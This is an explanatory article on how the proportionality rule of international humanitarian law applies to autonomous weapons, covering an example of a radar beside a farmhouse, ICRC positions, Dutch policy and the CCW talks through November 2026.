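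At seven, headquarters cancels the flight and the enemy withdraws the missiles, so the radar no longer matters to the operation. At eight, the weapon finds the radar beside a farmhouse and correctly calculates one expected death. It attacks because one is below its limit of two.

The ceiling of two was accepted in order to open the valley, which nobody needs any more. Zając might answer that a working radar is always worth something to the enemy, but that could justify only a lower ceiling.

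The commander has not necessarily broken the law. If headquarters could still reach the weapon at seven, it had a duty to call off the attack. If it could not, the answer depends on whether a reasonable commander at six o'clock would have expected the plan to change while the weapon was searching.

Zając compares a weapon with outdated instructions to a pilot who has lost radio contact, and considers neither case more criminal than the other. Both would be following an obsolete order, but a pilot might notice that the missile launchers had gone and hold fire, whereas this weapon only checks for a radar and counts people.

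Time is the easiest limit to adjust. Suppose, to invent another figure, that the radar has a 5 per cent chance of losing its value in any hour. The commander's judgement then has a chance of under 2 per cent of being out of date after twenty minutes, about 46 per cent after twelve hours and 71 per cent after a day. Real targets lose their value at different rates. In Zając's examples, a railway link that supplies the enemy will probably be just as important tomorrow, but a house at the centre of the enemy's defences may stop mattering within an hour.

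A larger search area causes other problems. Staff can study the farms on one hillside before the launch, but if the weapon may search a whole province and attack any radar it finds, they cannot know who lives beside each one. A ceiling of two expected deaths per radar would allow ten for five radars, even if destroying the first had already opened the route. The commander could add a limit for the whole mission, but would then have to judge the military advantage of the whole mission.

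An attack with a one-in-five chance of killing ten people has two expected deaths, so it would also satisfy a ceiling of two expected deaths, although the commander may have meant that no more than two people should die.

Maathuis (2026) finds the same weakness in current decision-support software. She writes that these tools often treat proportionality as a fixed threshold or a simple trade-off, and fail to capture how the judgement changes over time and from place to place.

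One remedy is that headquarters could constantly update the weapon's estimate of military advantage, an idea for which Zając cites pages 275 and 276 of van den Boogaard's 2015 article. Zając asks why an army with such good communications would not control the weapon remotely. He answers that a weak or jammed link might carry only small amounts of data.

He also quotes page 277, where van den Boogaard wrote that autonomous weapons "must be prevented from making decisions on an operational or strategic level" without the commander's input, because strategic and political factors enter at that level. The cancelled flight is one such factor. The passage seems to allow advance assessment, since a commander can give input before the launch, but in the example, input given at six was useless by eight.

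### What users must foresee, and where they use the weapons now

The ICRC set a demanding standard in October 2025. It treats each time a weapon selects and engages a target as an attack that begins when a human activates the weapon, because no human can make the legal assessment after that. At activation, users must therefore ensure that every possible strike will be lawful across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes in circumstances.

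The ICRC considers this possible only under strict limits, including on what the weapon may attack. It favours targets whose legal status is likely to stay the same between activation and strike, such as objects that are military by nature. The radar in the example is such an object, but it remained a lawful target after losing the value that justified the risk to the farmhouse. A commander therefore needs to ask how long the advantage will last as well as whether the target will still be military.

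Crootof and Roorda were confident that careful commanders could apply the existing rules. Martin wants the law adjusted, and thinks the question of why and how to do so has been neglected compared with the larger debates over whether autonomous weapons can obey current law and whether a treaty should restrict them. He uses proportionality as his test case because it requires such complex judgement, and he defends adjustments that fit the law's core principles. The radar example gives his view some support, because the present rule requires a commander to foresee what is reasonable but does not limit how long a weapon may act on one judgement or how far it may travel. The ICRC also wants new binding rules, though it holds that existing law already prohibits some autonomous weapons.

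The hardest cases mostly don't arise in current practice. According to the ICRC, armed forces generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships. Most of these weapons are used where there are no civilians, or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and human operators supervise almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Examples include the rapid-firing guns that defend ships against missiles and the systems that protect vehicles from incoming projectiles. Certain loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target, are also autonomous or have an autonomous mode.

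Mines are the main exception. The ICRC counts them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because the victim sets them off. Armies have used them with far fewer restrictions, and with terrible results for civilians. A mine may explode years after the person who laid it made any judgement about what it would hit.

In March 2026 the ICRC reissued its paper with a new summary, in which it warns of a trend towards looser limits on where armed forces may use autonomous weapons and against which targets. The crew of a gun that defends a ship from missiles in open water needs little foresight, but a commander who sends a loitering weapon to look for vehicles around a town has to predict where the civilians will be and how much military value each vehicle will still have when the weapon finds it.

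## What part has the article played in the UN talks on autonomous weapons?

No official document of the UN talks is known to cite *Proportionality and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, so there is no ground for saying that the article influenced them. Van den Boogaard did take part in the talks, however, and by his own account joined the Dutch delegation around 2020. Governments in the talks also cite proportionality, among other legal duties, when they argue for keeping human judgement in the use of autonomous weapons.

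### How the talks work

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. It has five, including ones on incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Rules on autonomous weapons could become a sixth, and a group of states submitted a draft "Protocol VI" in 2022.

States began holding informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014. Since 2017 they have met in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), where government delegations hold the discussions and bodies such as the ICRC contribute papers. In April 2015, a few months before van den Boogaard's article was published, only five delegations are known to have supported a ban or moratorium: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan.

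The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 states parties can block a decision. In 2022 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused certain states of using this rule as a veto. Some governments and campaigners want to move the talks elsewhere, as happened with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The Dutch foreign and defence ministers, Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), preferred to keep them in the CCW. They told parliament that all the relevant countries take part there, and that a treaty without the major military powers was unlikely to be effective.

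### Where others cite the article

An early citation was most likely to appear in *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control* (2015), a report by two bodies that advise the Dutch government, the Advisory Council on International Affairs and the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law. They adopted it in October, partly to guide the Dutch position at the CCW. None of its 94 notes cites van den Boogaard, although they do cite Roorda's paper on NATO targeting. He was also not among the four outside experts the drafting committee consulted. His article had been out for only about five weeks when the first of the two bodies approved the text.

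The advisers nevertheless came to similar views. They thought it highly unlikely that autonomous weapons could weigh military advantage against civilian harm by themselves within ten years, at least in most situations, because judging the advantage is partly subjective and circumstances can change quickly. They also doubted that such weapons would largely replace humans on the battlefield, because enemies increasingly fight among civilians and machines are of little use for winning over a local population. Schmitt had already written in 2013 that machines would struggle to judge military advantage, so the similarity doesn't show that the advisers drew on the article.

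Six years later the legal advisers commissioned a background paper, Boutin's *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021). It cites a good deal of the scholarship on human control, but none of its 28 notes refers to van den Boogaard's article. Nor do the six notes in the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). These three documents are a small sample of what governments and organisations have written for or about the talks in twelve years, so a citation may exist elsewhere. Diplomats could also have used the article's arguments without citing it.

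Gisel and Zając are among the scholars who have cited the article, but neither was writing about the UN talks. There is no confirmed citation in scholarship on the talks, such as Martin's article tracing the deadlock at the CCW.

### From lecturer to delegate

By March 2024 van den Boogaard was a legal counsel at the Dutch foreign ministry and had spent four years on the delegation to the GGE. As the group gathered for its first meeting of the year, he wrote a blog post in a personal capacity about what he had seen there. He does not mention the 2015 article or explain what he himself contributed.

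Dutch policy changed during those years. In 2015 the government's advisers rejected a moratorium as neither useful nor feasible. In *Autonomous weapon systems: The importance of regulation and investment* (2021), the same two bodies urged the government to seek a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which they defined as weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involvement, because they judged that such weapons cannot apply distinction, proportionality and precautions independently. Boutin had advised concentrating on existing law, with new guidance on how to apply it, before seeking a new treaty.

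Hoekstra and Ollongren accepted the call for a ban in full. They added that the ban's wording must not cover existing defences such as the Goalkeeper, a gun that protects ships from missiles, and the Patriot air defence system. They said human judgement is needed because the law places the duties of distinction, precaution and proportionality on the people who plan, authorise or carry out an attack.

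In *Warning! Obstacles Ahead! The Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, van den Boogaard (2024) argued that the main problem with weapons that have autonomous features is that some decisions in some settings are "not to be delegated to algorithms". His example was taking precautions and applying the proportionality rule in a complex, changing environment where civilians are present. Another reason he gave for keeping humans in control is that nobody may be able to predict what a self-learning system will do.

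Van den Boogaard saw little difficulty in using autonomous missile defences in unpopulated areas, partly because people exercise judgement and control long before the launch. The ministers had drawn almost the same contrast in 2022, between a missile coming in over the open sea and chaotic fighting in a crowded area. He may have helped shape that position or simply agreed with it.

Much of his post is about *meaningful human control*, a phrase that campaigners introduced and many states adopted. It means roughly that a person who uses a weapon must know enough about the weapon, the target and the surroundings to make an informed decision. He called the phrase a "lightning conductor". States could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is, so they tried to agree on how much human control its lawful use requires, but they could not agree on that either.

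In their 2015 report, the Dutch advisers called a weapon autonomous only if nobody could stop the attack once it had begun. A ship's gun with an operator standing by would not meet that definition, but the ICRC calls it autonomous. Two governments could therefore disagree about banning "autonomous weapons" even if they held the same view of every weapon in service. Van den Boogaard wrote that he had seen states miss possible agreements in this way.

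Boutin has a different explanation for what happened to the phrase. She noticed the debate moving from human control to *human-machine interaction*, perhaps because people had realised that technology affects how its users decide. A soldier with seconds to approve a target that software picked from millions of data points is formally in control but has very little basis for the decision. Both explanations can be right, since the first is about why diplomats adopted the phrase and Boutin's is about why it proved inadequate.

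### What changed between 2015 and 2024

Van den Boogaard remained concerned about handing the proportionality assessment to a machine, and he continued to tolerate autonomous weapons where there are no civilians. His example was the high seas in 2016 and missile defence in unpopulated areas in 2024.

The 2015 conclusion drew the dividing line by level of command, which the 2024 post does not mention. In the post, the line depends on whether the setting is complex and whether civilians are in it. Both texts call for human judgement when an attacker plans forty strikes to capture a village. For a single strike on a tank with a family beside it, the 2015 conclusion leaves open whether human judgement is needed, while the 2024 example seems to require it.

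His reasons also shifted somewhat. In 2015 he argued partly from doubt about what machines could manage. In 2024 he wrote that the law itself may not allow anyone to exclude human judgement in certain settings, and better technology would not change that. But the 2015 article had already insisted on a commander's input at the higher levels, and a few sentences in a blog post are weak evidence that he changed his mind. He may have left out the levels of command because delegates were discussing weapons rather than campaigns.

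The post does not say when a human must make the judgement. His remark about missile defence suggests that judgement well before launch can be enough in a simple setting. States have yet to settle the harder question of whether it can be enough in a town.

### Proportionality in the negotiating texts

The most tangible early result of the talks was a list of eleven Guiding Principles, which the CCW's member states endorsed in 2019. Principle (a) affirms that IHL "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems", which covers proportionality without naming it. Moyes (2019), writing for the British organisation Article 36, objected that the principle adds nothing, since IHL can be assumed to govern weapons used in armed conflict. In his view it also narrows the discussion, because it leaves out human rights law and does not address where and when IHL applies.

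Under principle (c), human-machine interaction may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life. This allows for advance assessment, since a commander's decision before activation falls within one of those stages. The principle does not specify how long before the strike the commander may make that decision.

In 2021 France and Germany proposed a two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. A larger group of states resubmitted the idea in 2022. The resubmission is probably the 2022 working paper from Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden listed in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), a collection by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

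Van den Boogaard suggested that the first tier might be reduced to one sentence prohibiting autonomous weapons that cannot be used in accordance with IHL. Such a sentence would forbid only what the law already forbids. It would also do little about proportionality, because it would not cover a weapon that cannot weigh civilian harm but can still operate lawfully in the open ocean. Proportionality would then depend almost entirely on the second tier, where states would decide where, for how long and against which targets people may use the weapon.

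The CCW Group of Governmental Experts met for ten days in March and May 2023. After reading its report, van den Boogaard thought one could argue that regulation was still at an early stage. After a decade, states had no agreed definition and no emerging consensus on which weapons to prohibit or what an instrument should look like. He was still fairly hopeful, because the discussion was lively and all five permanent members of the UN Security Council took part. He criticized some states for being in no hurry to regulate, and others for seeming to want a quick and complete ban that their opponents might never accept.

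For 2024 to 2026 the group had a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This was not a mandate to negotiate a treaty, as Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* (2025) explains. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, collected possible rules in a "rolling text" that he revised as the discussion went on. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists one of his background papers, on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that in January 2026 he presented his latest changes to observers, including campaigners and states outside the CCW.

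By the summer of 2026 the text had become part of the group's draft report. The ICRC's working paper describes its main provisions:

- Paragraph 32 prohibits using an autonomous weapon if the user cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as IHL requires.
- Paragraph 36 requires human judgement and control, and sets out specific measures for putting them into practice.
- Paragraphs 38 and 39 cover the weapon's whole life, including tests in realistic and varied conditions, and require it to be adequately predictable and reliable.

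The ICRC connects paragraph 32 with the ban on indiscriminate attacks, but the paragraph also matters for proportionality, because a commander who cannot anticipate what a weapon will do cannot estimate how many civilians it may kill. Proportionality also depends on the target's military value. In the earlier example of the radar beside a farmhouse, the weapon behaved as expected, but the radar was no longer worth attacking. Only the human judgement that paragraph 36 requires could address this problem.

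The ICRC considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty but wanted two additions. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The other was a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, which the ICRC had already favoured in 2025. Earlier versions of the rolling text had contained this restriction, but the chair's draft did not. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. The bus is a lawful target during that time, but it may be carrying only civilians again by the time a weapon detects it. Destroying it would then bring no military advantage.

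### The decision of November 2026

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026, and the next step fell to the CCW's Review Conference in November. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). They were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, according to *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), in which the news site Bot Mutiny relays the *Guardian*'s reporting. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee dealing with the subject, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028.

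Support for rules on autonomous weapons was broad. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Van den Boogaard noted in his post that the Netherlands supported a binding instrument by 2024.

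Russia and the United States resisted. The Science Diplomat (November 2026) reports in "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" that the United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. The *Guardian* reported that an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. Opponents of new rules have generally argued that existing law is adequate, and others have said it is too early to negotiate a text. Hoekstra and Ollongren gave another explanation in 2022, writing that because of the weapons' strategic importance, major military powers had little interest in a process that might restrict them.

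On 21 November the conference agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draw up a text, and The Science Diplomat reports that states left open whether it will be legally binding. States agreed on further work but not on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, so *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) is closer to the outcome than the *Guardian*, which treated it as the collapse of the treaty talks.

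The proportionality rule binds states regardless of what the experts write. If the new text is non-binding, it will not add a treaty limit on how long a weapon may search for targets, or a treaty duty to ensure that a person can call the weapon back.
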